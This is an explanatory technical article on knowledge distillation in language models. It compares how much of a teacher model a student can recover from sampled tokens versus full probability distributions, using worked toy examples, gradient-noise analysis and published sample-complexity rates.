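# How much of a teacher model survives in its sampled tokens, compared with its full probabilities

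## What a teacher model outputs and what a student may see

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Bucilua and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 to compress a large model into a small one, according to *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models. They generated synthetic data with the teacher and trained a small classifier on it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the name "distillation" to a version in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. Developers of language models now use both kinds of training material, the text a teacher writes and the probabilities from which that text is sampled.

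Text records one sampled token at each step, while the full probabilities also cover the tokens that were not sampled. How much of the teacher is lost when only the text remains depends on whether the text contains the information, whether a learner could extract it from a realistic amount of text, and whether a given student can do so with its own architecture and training.

### From logits to tokens

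A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries or more, but four are enough for an example. Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of" and the vocabulary holds only *tea*, *coffee*, *milk* and *sand*. The teacher gives them the logits 4.25, 3.00, 2.20 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are about 70, 20, 9 and 1, which add up to 100, so softmax yields

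p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01).

The probabilities p are the teacher's full distribution at that point in the text. Adding the same constant to all four logits would leave p unchanged, so the probabilities determine the logits up to a constant. For most purposes, it doesn't matter which of the two a student can access.

Hinton and colleagues divide each logit zᵢ by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

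pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At T = 1 the example gives p as above. At T = 2 the distribution flattens to about (0.50, 0.27, 0.18, 0.06), and at T = 0.5 it sharpens to about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02, 0.0002). The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same at every temperature.

To produce text, a program has to pick one token, append it and run the model again on the longer text. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities: *tea* seven times in ten, *coffee* one time in five, *sand* one time in a hundred. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here *tea*. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero. Many interfaces also offer top_p, or nucleus sampling. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, defines it as restricting the draw to the tokens that make up a chosen share of the probability. With top_p at 0.9, only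 *tea* and *coffee* could appear in the example.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

Suppose a student gives the same four tokens the probabilities q = (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). Three standard quantities describe how well q matches p, and *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) uses all three.

Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q over tokens drawn from the teacher:

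−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = 0.70 × 0.511 + 0.20 × 1.386 + 0.09 × 2.303 + 0.01 × 2.996 ≈ 0.872 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p, when it is the teacher's own entropy. That entropy is 0.834 nats in the example, and measures how unpredictable the teacher's draws are.

KL divergence is the excess over that minimum:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≈ 0.872 − 0.834 = 0.038 nats.

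The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so any change to the student that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. KL divergence is not symmetric. The calculation above averages over the teacher's tokens, which gives the forward KL. Averaging over the student's tokens gives the reverse KL, which is 0.054 nats here. The reverse KL is higher because the student gives *sand* five times the teacher's probability, and averaging over the student's tokens puts more weight on that error.

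Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.10. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The choice of measure matters most for rare tokens. A student with probabilities (0.71, 0.20, 0.09, 0) would have a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the teacher, but its forward KL would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a token the teacher sometimes produces.

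Soft distillation trains the student to match all of p, while hard distillation trains it only on the tokens the teacher outputs. If the teacher produces *coffee*, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats. Zhao and Zhu write this loss as the cross-entropy between the student and a distribution that puts all its weight on *coffee*.

### Dark knowledge

The usual case for soft distillation rests on Hinton and colleagues' observation that ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer but also leaves some probability spread very unevenly over the wrong ones. A good image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. They argue that these relative probabilities carry a lot of information about how the teacher generalizes. In the cup example, *milk*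 is nine times as probable as *sand*. A student can learn that ratio directly from p, but not from the single token *coffee*.

The term "dark knowledge" comes from a talk by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The slides, *Dark knowledge*, show a picture of a dog for which a group of models gives *dog* a probability of 0.9, *cat* 0.1, *cow* one in a million and *car* one in a billion. The difference between cow and car is real information, but both probabilities are practically zero. Raising the temperature lifts them to 0.05 and 0.005, where a student can learn from them. The knowledge is "dark" in that the chosen answer hides it completely and the raw probabilities nearly do. The slides also say that a target that only names one of N classes constrains the function being learned by at most log N bits on average, which is two bits for a vocabulary of four.

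High temperatures are necessary because cross-entropy hardly responds to probabilities near zero. Hinton and colleagues show that when the temperature is high compared with the logits, matching the softened probabilities amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, once each set is centered on zero. Very negative logits then count as much as large ones. Whether this helps has to be tested, because ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits and they may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures worked best for very small students.

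The best-known evidence in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" comes from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In a second experiment, the student's training data contained no images of a 3, and the student missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors came from one badly set parameter, the student's overall bias against answering "3". With that bias corrected, the student recognized 98.6% of the threes. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits, such as 2s, 5s and 8s.

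A speech recognition experiment in the slides suggests that a student can learn from much less data when it has the teacher's probabilities. With them and 3% of the training data, a student converged to classifying 57.0% of audio frames correctly, close to the teacher's 58.9%. A student trained on the same data without them peaked at 44.5% and then got much worse.

These results establish that soft targets help, but they are weaker evidence for why. Zhao and Zhu point out that distillation also works in binary classification, where there is only one wrong answer and so no pattern among wrong answers to learn. They credit this objection to Müller and colleagues. Hinton and his co-authors gave a second reason in the slides, calling soft targets a very good regularizer that prevents overconfident predictions. Both experiments compared training on the teacher's probabilities with training on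 a dataset's true labels. Neither included a student trained on random draws from the teacher, which is the case that matters for sampled text.

### Levels of access

Who runs the teacher determines which of its outputs a student's developers can use. The table ranks the possibilities from most to least informative, for a position in the text where the teacher samples *coffee*.

| Access | What the student's developers receive |
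|---|---|
| Full distribution | *tea* 0.70, *coffee* 0.20, *milk* 0.09, *sand* 0.01 |
| Top-K list, here with K = 2 | *tea* 0.70, *coffee* 0.20 |
| Probability of the sampled token only | *coffee*, 0.20 |
| Sampled token | *coffee* |
| Greedy output | *tea*, on every run |
| Filtered samples | *coffee* if the text passes the filter, otherwise nothing |

Every other row can be produced from the full distribution. The order of the lower rows is less strict, because a top-K list never includes a token below its cut-off, while the probability of the sampled token occasionally gives an exact figure for a rare one. Filtered samples come last because a filter only removes text, but they can still hold more information than greedy output. If a filter rejects every *coffee* in the example, the surviving tokens follow the distribution (0.875, 0, 0.1125, 0.0125), in which *milk* is still nine times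 as frequent as *sand*, whereas greedy text contains neither. Filtering is central to the study of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that appears unrelated to it.

Papers usually reduce the ranking to two categories. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) calls distillation white-box when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and black-box when only the teacher's text is available. A short list of probabilities from a commercial interface does not clearly fit either category.

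Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute every logit at every position, but storing them all is difficult. At two bytes per number and 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the full distributions for a billion tokens of text would fill about 200 terabytes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists top-K logits as the space-saving substitute for the full set. Some papers no longer distinguish the two. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses "logit-based distillation" to mean training on the probabilities of the k most likely tokens.

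Commercial access to models' token probabilities has narrowed over time. Zhao and Zhu illustrated this in 2023 with three OpenAI models. GPT-2 was open, so its logits were available. An early GPT-3 interface returned the log-probability of each token it generated, while the GPT-4 interface returned only the response. Zhao and Zhu concluded that owners are likely to release less of this extra information for more powerful models.

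OpenAI later restored partial access to its models' probabilities. Its reference page describes an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities. If the sampled token falls outside the top 20, the interface reports −9999 instead of its actual log-probability. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts requests for log-probabilities only when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none", so that it answers without first reasoning in hidden text. The original GPT-5 returns an error at every reasoning setting.

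The same condition applies to OpenAI's newer models. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide current in November 2026, the company tells developers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top_p from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, do not support that setting, so a developer who wants to distill either of them gets only text and cannot set the sampling temperature or switch to greedy decoding. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so developers can still get the top-20 list from them. Those probabilities come from the model answering without reasoning, and may differ from those behind the answers it gives after reasoning.

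The distillation literature describes access to other companies' models as text-only. *SODA* (2026) says the interfaces for Claude and GPT-5 provide only generated text. *KDFP* treats black-box methods as the only option for proprietary teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is right for OpenAI's best models but too sweeping for its smaller ones. Matching distributions token by token also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which distills web-browsing agents, notes that the strongest teachers usually provide neither a full distribution nor a shared tokenizer.

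The standard method under these conditions is sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's complete outputs. Ye and colleagues, for instance, collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and used them to train students from the open Qwen and Llama families.

### Three meanings of "hard label"

Distillation research often contrasts soft labels with hard labels. A soft label is the teacher's distribution, sometimes computed at a raised temperature. "Hard label" has three meanings, and findings about one do not carry over to the others.

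In the older literature, a hard label is the true answer in a dataset. Hinton and colleagues use "hard targets" in this sense. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) uses hard labels in the same sense and finds that adding a small share of them to the soft ones can correct a teacher's mistakes. This works because the true answer comes from outside the teacher. If a person wrote "She poured a cup of milk", the hard label is *milk*, whatever the teacher's probabilities are.

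Elsewhere, the hard label is the teacher's most probable answer. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) defines "hard-label distillation" this way and reports that, for its image classifiers, the method beat training on the teacher's probabilities. In the cup example, the label is then always *tea*. A student that fits these labels perfectly assigns probabilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), a total variation of 0.30 from the teacher, and more labels for the same text will not bring it closer.

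Zhao and Zhu use "hard label" for a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and warn that their usage differs from Hinton's. Under their usage, the label is *tea* in 70% of draws, *coffee* in 20%, *milk* in 9% and *sand* in 1%. Such labels cannot correct the teacher's errors as true answers can, because they reproduce those errors at the teacher's own rate. But over many draws the proportions approach p, including the small probabilities that are lost when only the most probable answer is kept. Text sampled from a language model at temperature 1 consists of hard labels of this kind. The MNIST comparison used true labels and the image classifiers were trained on top answers, so neither shows how much of a teacher is preserved in sampled text.

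## Why sampled tokens and full probabilities aim at the same student

A sampled token carries far less information than the distribution it was drawn from, but training on either pushes a student toward the same probabilities. The teacher samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so the average loss on sampled tokens approaches the loss on the full distribution over many draws.

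### The expectation identity

In the cup example, the teacher's probabilities are p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01) and the student's are q = (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). The student's loss on a sampled token is −ln q for that token. Weighting the four possible losses by how often the teacher produces each token gives 0.872 nats, the cross-entropy between the teacher and the student. In general, for a token y sampled from p,

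E[−ln q_y] = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where E is the average over draws and H(p) is the teacher's entropy. The left side is the average loss in hard distillation, and the middle is the loss in soft distillation.

The equality holds for every q, so with unlimited samples the two methods have the same best student, even if that student is too small to reproduce the teacher. A student that can represent p does best by matching it. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) likewise prove that training a classifier on single labels has the same optimum as training it on the true class probabilities, provided the student can represent those probabilities (*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*).

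The identity applies only to forward KL. Reverse KL averages ln(q/p) over the student's tokens, so computing it requires the teacher's probability for each token the student produces. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that samples from the teacher are not enough for this. A student able to copy the teacher exactly has the same optimum under either divergence, but a smaller student may make different errors under each.

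### Gradients and noise

Training adjusts the student's logits z in the direction that lowers the loss. For a sampled token y, the loss is

−ln q_y = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y.

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives the gradient q − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. For the full distribution, the same calculation gives q − p. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, derive this gradient and show that any unbiased way of sampling the teacher's distribution preserves it on average. In the example, the possible gradients are:

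| Training signal | *tea* | *coffee* | *milk* | *sand* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| *tea* sampled (70% of draws) | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| *coffee* sampled (20%) | +0.60 | −0.75 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| *milk* sampled (9%) | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.90 | +0.05 |
| *sand* sampled (1%) | +0.60 | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.95 |

A negative entry means that training raises the logit. The four lower rows, weighted by their frequencies, average exactly to the top row. For *tea*, the average is 0.70 × (−0.40) + 0.30 × 0.60 = −0.10. But a single draw can move a logit in the wrong direction. For example, the student already gives *tea* too little probability, and a draw of *coffee* lowers it further.

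The noise in a single draw is the difference between the two gradients, p − e_y. Each entry of e_y is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding these up gives the mean squared size of the noise:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ² = 1 − 0.538 ≈ 0.46.

The squared size of the soft gradient is 0.014. Averaging n independent draws divides the noise by n, so about 33 draws at this point in the text would bring the noise down to that level. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds the same 1/n rate in linear regression, both for the noise in the training data and for the differences between students trained on separate samples.

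The sum Σ pᵢ² is also the average probability of a sampled token. A sample is almost as good as the full distribution when the teacher is nearly certain of the next token, but the noise approaches 1 as the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens.

The noise does not depend on q, so it doesn't shrink as the student improves. When q equals p, the soft gradient is zero at every prefix (the text before the next token), while the sampled gradient still has a mean squared size of 0.46. Morad and colleagues analyze the effect on stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on small random batches. With exact probabilities as labels, their bound on the distance to the best parameters shrinks toward zero. With single labels, the standard bound has an extra term proportional to the learning rate, so it only guarantees that the student ends up near the optimum.

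These bounds assume a well-behaved loss and a student that can represent the true probabilities. In a synthetic experiment, Morad and colleagues found that students approached the minimum at the same speed with both kinds of label, but the one trained on exact probabilities settled there while the others kept fluctuating around it. Reducing the learning rate shrinks the fluctuations but slows training.

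### What 100 draws reveal

Suppose the teacher completes "She poured a cup of" 100 times, and the student's developers estimate each next token's probability by counting how often it appears. If the teacher gives token i a probability of pᵢ, the standard error of that token's estimate is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/100).

| Token | Probability | Standard error | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tea* | 0.70 | 0.046 | practically 0 |
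| *coffee* | 0.20 | 0.040 | practically 0 |
| *milk* | 0.09 | 0.029 | 0.00008 |
| *sand* | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

The estimate for *tea* is usually within a few percentage points of the truth. For *sand*, the standard error is as large as the probability itself, and the word is missing from the sample more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A student flexible enough to fit the 100 draws perfectly would reproduce the observed frequencies. If *sand* never appeared, the student's probability for it would approach zero, and the forward KL would grow without limit.

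More draws fix this, but slowly. It takes about 300 draws for a 95% chance of seeing *sand* at least once, and about 9,900 to reduce the standard error of its estimated probability to a tenth of the true value. The full distribution gives all four probabilities exactly in one pass through the teacher. These draw counts apply to estimating probabilities by counting tokens at one prefix, whereas minimax rates describe the best that any method could do.

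### The variance account of soft labels

The same reasoning could explain why soft labels help at all. Many inputs do not determine their label. Each input has a true distribution over labels, and a dataset usually records one draw from it. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) compares training on such a dataset with training on the true probabilities, which an ideal "Bayes teacher" supplies. On a finite set of examples, both training losses are unbiased estimates of the loss on the whole population, but the Bayes teacher's version has equal or lower variance.

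*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows directly from a standard rule for splitting up variance:

variance of the loss = variance between inputs + average variance from the draw of the label.

Soft labels eliminate the second term. They make no difference if the label is certain or if the student's loss is the same for every possible label. In the cup example, the loss on one draw has a standard deviation of 0.61 nats around its mean of 0.872. Averaging over 100 draws reduces the standard error to 0.061 nats, which is still more than the student's KL divergence of 0.038.

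Menon and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic problem for which they could calculate the true probabilities. They drew points from two overlapping ten-dimensional bell curves and trained a linear classifier to tell which curve each point came from, running 100 trials at each training set size from 5 to 500 points. With few points, training on the true probabilities was noticeably more accurate than training on single labels, but the gap narrowed as the number of points grew. The identity predicts this because a larger dataset averages away the noise in single labels.

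A real teacher only approximates the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the resulting error with two terms. One shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other depends on how far the teacher is from the true probabilities, so more data cannot remove it. In an experiment on images in 100 categories, they trained teachers of 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers. The 14-layer teacher, which had the best probabilities, produced the best student.

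If the goal is to copy the teacher, errors included, the teacher's distribution is the true distribution, so the second term disappears. That leaves only the variance, which shrinks with more samples. By this account, sampled tokens contain dark knowledge, but conveying it takes many tokens.

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that lower variance in the training loss does not by itself explain why students become more accurate. Menon and colleagues link lower variance to accuracy through a bound on the student's error, but they acknowledge that their bounds may be loose and that the bounds do not establish what is necessary for distillation to work.

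### From single tokens to whole texts

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prefix before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The KL divergence splits up in the same way, by what is known as the chain rule:

KL(teacher's texts‖student's texts) = Σₙ E[KL(pₙ‖qₙ)].

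Here pₙ and qₙ are the two models' distributions for token n, and the average is over prefixes that the teacher writes. In an appendix to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) prove this identity and the corresponding one for reverse KL, which averages over prefixes that the student writes.

For a two-token example, take the divergence of 0.038 nats at the first token. Suppose the divergence at the second is 0.02 after *tea*, 0.05 after *coffee*, 0.10 after *milk* and 0.30 after *sand*. The total is

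0.038 + 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.074 nats.

The student imitates the teacher worst after *sand*, but this contributes only 0.003 nats because the teacher rarely writes *sand*. Hard and soft distillation on the teacher's texts both weight each prefix by how often the teacher writes it. Hard distillation samples the prefixes and the next token. Soft distillation uses the teacher's exact probabilities for the next token. This removes the randomness in the next token, but the prefixes are still sampled.

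### Learning from one token per prefix

The 100-draw example assumed that the teacher completed the same prefix repeatedly, which seldom happens in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prefixes, so apart from common openings, a student typically sees each prefix once, followed by a single token.

A student that stored a separate distribution for each prefix would learn very little from this. After one *coffee*, it would assign probabilities of (0, 1, 0, 0). A neural network, however, uses the same weights for every prefix. Zucchet and Linderman illustrate this with a toy language model in which each prefix i is represented by a vector hᵢ and its logits are Whᵢ, with one shared matrix of weights W. For sampled tokens yᵢ, the gradient for W is

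Σᵢ (qᵢ − e_yᵢ) hᵢᵀ.

Suppose 100 different prefixes, such as "He ordered a mug of" and "They shared a pot of", have nearly the same vector. The one-hot vectors for their sampled tokens then add up to a count of each token, and W receives almost the same signal as from 100 draws at a single prefix. If the teacher's distributions at these prefixes are also similar, the student can learn their approximate shape from the combined counts, which it couldn't do from the one token sampled at any single prefix.

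If the teacher gives two prefixes different distributions but the student represents the prefixes alike, pooling makes the student learn an average of the two distributions, however many samples it trains on. The samples may contain enough information to tell the prefixes apart, but this student cannot use it. Soft distillation has the same problem because the limit comes from the student.

Real language models are evidence that pooling works. Ordinary pretraining can be seen as hard distillation from an implicit teacher, the distribution of human-written text, which supplies one token per prefix. Zucchet and Linderman use this view to derive the testable prediction that a student trained to a minimum should have an average entropy equal to its training loss. Multiplying all of the student's logits by 1 + ε, for a tiny ε, changes its loss at the rate Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ. At a minimum, this rate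 must average zero over the training data. The mean of −ln q is then the same whether the tokens come from the student, which gives its entropy, or from the teacher, which gives the training loss.

Zucchet and Linderman checked whether entropy equals loss in OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The two matched closely across model sizes on the data each model had last been trained on, and they also matched for Pythia, another open family. A model that had memorized one token per prefix would pass this test too, but its entropy and loss would both be near zero. OLMo 2 instead spreads its probability over several tokens, by about the right amount on average. Individual distributions can still be wrong when the average is right, and Zucchet and Linderman note that the equality does not require the student to be close to its teacher.

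Anshumann and colleagues measured calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. They trained two students of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. One learned only from the token that came next in the text, and the other from the full probabilities of Llama-3-8B, an open model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3% for the first student and 0.2% for the second. The first student's tokens came from web pages rather than from the teacher, but the result shows that a student can learn from one token per prefix without becoming overconfident.

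### Where the identity fails

The identity holds only if the training tokens are random draws from the distribution the student is supposed to learn. Several common practices break this condition.

Greedy decoding breaks it completely. The samples have no noise at all, but their target is (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of p.

A sampling temperature other than 1 changes the distribution the student learns. At T = 0.5, the teacher's text follows the sharper distribution (0.91, 0.07, 0.02, 0.0002). Developers who know the temperature could in principle recover the original distribution by running the finished student at T = 2, but they would need more samples because *sand* is about 54 times rarer than at T = 1. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities can instead weight each draw to correct for the changed sampling. Anshumann and colleagues tried this with probabilities raised to a power before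 sampling. Powers of 0.8 and 1.2 worked about as well as ordinary sampling, but drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary was so noisy that training diverged.

Truncated sampling removes part of the teacher's distribution. With top_p at 0.9, the tokens are sampled with probabilities (0.78, 0.22, 0, 0), so neither more samples nor reweighting can recover *milk* or *sand* at that prefix. Keeping only the teacher's top-K probabilities biases soft distillation in a similar way.

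Filtering the teacher's responses changes the student's target distribution, even when the responses were sampled correctly. Suppose a filter removes texts that violate a format rule. Half of the texts that begin with *coffee* violate it later on, while all the others comply. After filtering, the first token follows (0.78, 0.11, 0.10, 0.01). The share of *coffee* has nearly halved, although the rule doesn't concern that word. Choosing which prompts to send to the teacher changes how much each prefix counts, but not the distribution of tokens after it, as long as developers keep every response.

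Dividing each text's loss by its length, which gives every text equal weight, is a less obvious form of selection. If texts that begin with *coffee* are twice as long as the others, each *coffee* counts half as much, and the target moves to the same (0.78, 0.11, 0.10, 0.01).

Soft distillation is less exposed to these problems because the sampling method affects only the prefixes, whereas in hard distillation it also affects the target. Piskorz and colleagues tested soft distillation on medical questions. They sampled the teacher's text at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.5, but left the probabilities the student was trained to match unchanged. With forward KL and the lower of two learning rates, the student's accuracy went from 68.2% to 68.0%. At the higher rate, it fell from 62.8% to 60.7%.

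### Replacing full probabilities with single draws

The identity guarantees equal gradients only on average, so real training runs can still give different results. Common techniques such as the Adam optimizer and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, respond to the gradient's size as well as its direction. Noise can therefore change the average update even if the average gradient stays the same.

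Piskorz and colleagues ran a direct check in September 2026. They compared training on text written by the teacher with training on text written by the student, using both forward and reverse KL. They calculated the divergence over the whole vocabulary in the main experiments, and repeated the comparison in Appendix A.2 with an estimate from a single token at each position.

They trained the student, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on Countdown-3, an arithmetic puzzle with three numbers. Training ran for 150 steps at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, with three random seeds for each learning rate. For forward KL, they drew one token from the teacher at each position and used the hard-distillation loss, −ln q. For reverse KL, they drew the token from the student and weighted its gradient by ln(q/p). The draw was independent of the token that came next in the text, so they could combine either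 divergence with either source of text.

Piskorz and colleagues conclude that using one sampled token instead of the full vocabulary does not materially change the findings of their main experiments. With single-token estimates, forward KL still gave substantially higher accuracy than reverse KL and was less sensitive to other settings, and who wrote the text still made little difference. The learning rate still had the most influence on how much the student forgot of its other skills and how many of its parameters changed.

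The study's conditions favored sampling. Its teachers gave an average probability of about 90% to the tokens in their own text, and a temperature of 0.5 made the targets even sharper. By the formula above, the noise per token on teacher-written text was around 0.1 or less, compared with 0.46 in the cup example. The check also covered only one small student and one task. It measured accuracy on puzzles, which could stay high even if the student had learned the wrong probabilities for rare tokens.

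## How many samples it takes to recover a teacher's distribution

Training on sampled tokens and training on full probabilities have the same target but approach it at different speeds. Zhao and Zhu work out these speeds for the simplest possible teacher, a table of probabilities with a row for each of S possible inputs and a column for each of A possible labels.

The student learns from n examples, each made by picking an input at random and having the teacher draw a label from its row for that input. The student's error is the total variation distance between its row and the teacher's, averaged over inputs and weighted by how often each input comes up. Zhao and Zhu put no other conditions on the teacher, which doesn't have to be accurate or even a trained model.

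They derive the minimax rate for three levels of access. This rate is the lowest error that any learning method can guarantee with the least favorable teacher and input frequencies. The table gives the rates, their values for S = 1,000, A = 100 and n = 10 million, and the number of examples needed to reduce the error to 0.01.

| What comes with each input | Best guaranteed error | Error in the example | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
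|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label | √(SA/n) | 0.1 | 1 billion |
| Sampled label and its probability | SA/n | 0.01 | 10 million |
| Full distribution | S/n | 0.0001 | 100,000 |

The figures leave out constant factors and assume that n is fairly large. The rate for sampled labels, for instance, applies once n reaches SA/4, which is 25,000 examples here.

### Where the rates come from

With sampled labels alone, the student can do little better than estimate each label's probability as its share of the draws at that input. Minimizing cross-entropy in a table gives the same estimate. If inputs are equally common, each gets m = n/S draws, and a label with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), as in the 100-draw example. Half the sum of these errors over all A labels is at most ½√(A/m), which equals ½√(SA/n). In the example, m is 10,000 and the bound is 0.05. Because of the square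 root, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

Zhao and Zhu prove that no method can improve on this rate by constructing a teacher whose labels come in pairs, one with probability slightly above 1/A and the other slightly below. For the numbers above, the two probabilities are 0.01025 and 0.00975. In 10,000 draws, the two labels would appear about 102 and 98 times, give or take 10 each, so the student often can't determine which is more probable. The student makes a small error on many pairs, and these errors add up to the stated rate.

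If each sampled label comes with its exact probability, one appearance is enough to learn that entry of the table, so errors come only from labels that never appeared. A label with probability p is absent from m draws with probability (1 − p)^m, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^m to the missing probability. This contribution is almost zero for common labels, which nearly always appear, and for extremely rare ones, because p is so small. It is largest, about 0.37/m, when p is about 1/m. Over A labels and S inputs, this worst case gives an error proportional to SA/n.

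With full distributions, a single example of an input gives the student the teacher's probability for every label, and further examples of the same input add nothing. The only remaining errors are on inputs the student never saw. The same calculation, with inputs in place of labels, gives a rate of S/n, which doesn't depend on the number of labels.

These rates come from three different worst cases, and Zhao and Zhu conjecture that no single teacher produces all three. For most teachers, the advantage of having probabilities is larger than it appears in the table. For example, if a teacher gives all 100 labels the same probability at every input, the chance that a particular label has not appeared after 10,000 draws at an input is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A student that sees the probability of each sampled label therefore almost certainly knows all 100 probabilities, while a student that only counts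 labels still has an error of about 0.04.

Zhao and Zhu checked the rates in simulations. In one set, the teacher put half its probability on one label and spread the other half evenly over all the labels. With 100 inputs and 25 labels, students with full distributions learned fastest and students with only sampled labels learned slowest. In another set, they built a worst-case teacher for each level of access, made it harder as n grew, and averaged each result over 64,000 runs. The error fell as n to the power −0.5 for sampled labels and −1 for the other two levels of access. Both results match the theory, but the teachers were tables of the kind the proofs describe, so the simulations don't test whether the rates apply to neural networks.

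### When the teacher is nearly certain

The square-root rate is too pessimistic for a teacher that almost always gives the same answer to the same input. Let ξ be the highest probability, over all inputs, that the teacher gives something other than its favorite answer. Zhao and Zhu show that the average error of a student that counts labels is at most about

√(ξSA/n) + S/n.

The bound improves because the variance of a count, p(1 − p), is small when p is close to 0 or 1. The second term covers inputs that never appeared. If the teacher gives its top answer at least 90% of the time at every input, ξ is 0.1 and the error in the example falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. If ξ is as small as 1/n, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as fast as with full distributions. In simulations, students with only sampled labels also learned at this faster rate on the worst cases for the two richer kinds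 of access, where the teacher was almost certain.

A student can achieve the fast rate without learning anything about a teacher's less likely answers. If the teacher departs from its top answer only once in n draws, a student that always gives the top answer is within 1/n of the teacher in total variation. The bound also depends on the input where the teacher is least certain. A language model may put almost all its probability on one token in the middle of a word but spread it over many tokens at the start of a story, and the second kind of prefix is enough to bring back the slow rate.

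### A loss that learns the wrong distribution

The second row of the table, a sampled label with its probability, corresponds to what the early GPT-3 interface returned. It is easy to misuse. A developer who has the probability of only the sampled token y might imitate soft distillation by weighting that token's loss by its probability:

−p_y ln q_y.

Multiplying by p_y is a mistake because it counts the probability twice, since the teacher already produces each token in proportion to its probability. The average loss becomes −Σ pᵢ² ln qᵢ, which is minimized at qᵢ = pᵢ²/Σⱼ pⱼ². Zhao and Zhu prove that a student trained this way converges to this squared, renormalized distribution. For "She poured a cup of", the result is as follows.

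| Token | Teacher's probability | Squared | Student's probability after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tea* | 0.70 | 0.4900 | 0.910 |
| *coffee* | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.074 |
| *milk* | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.015 |
| *sand* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

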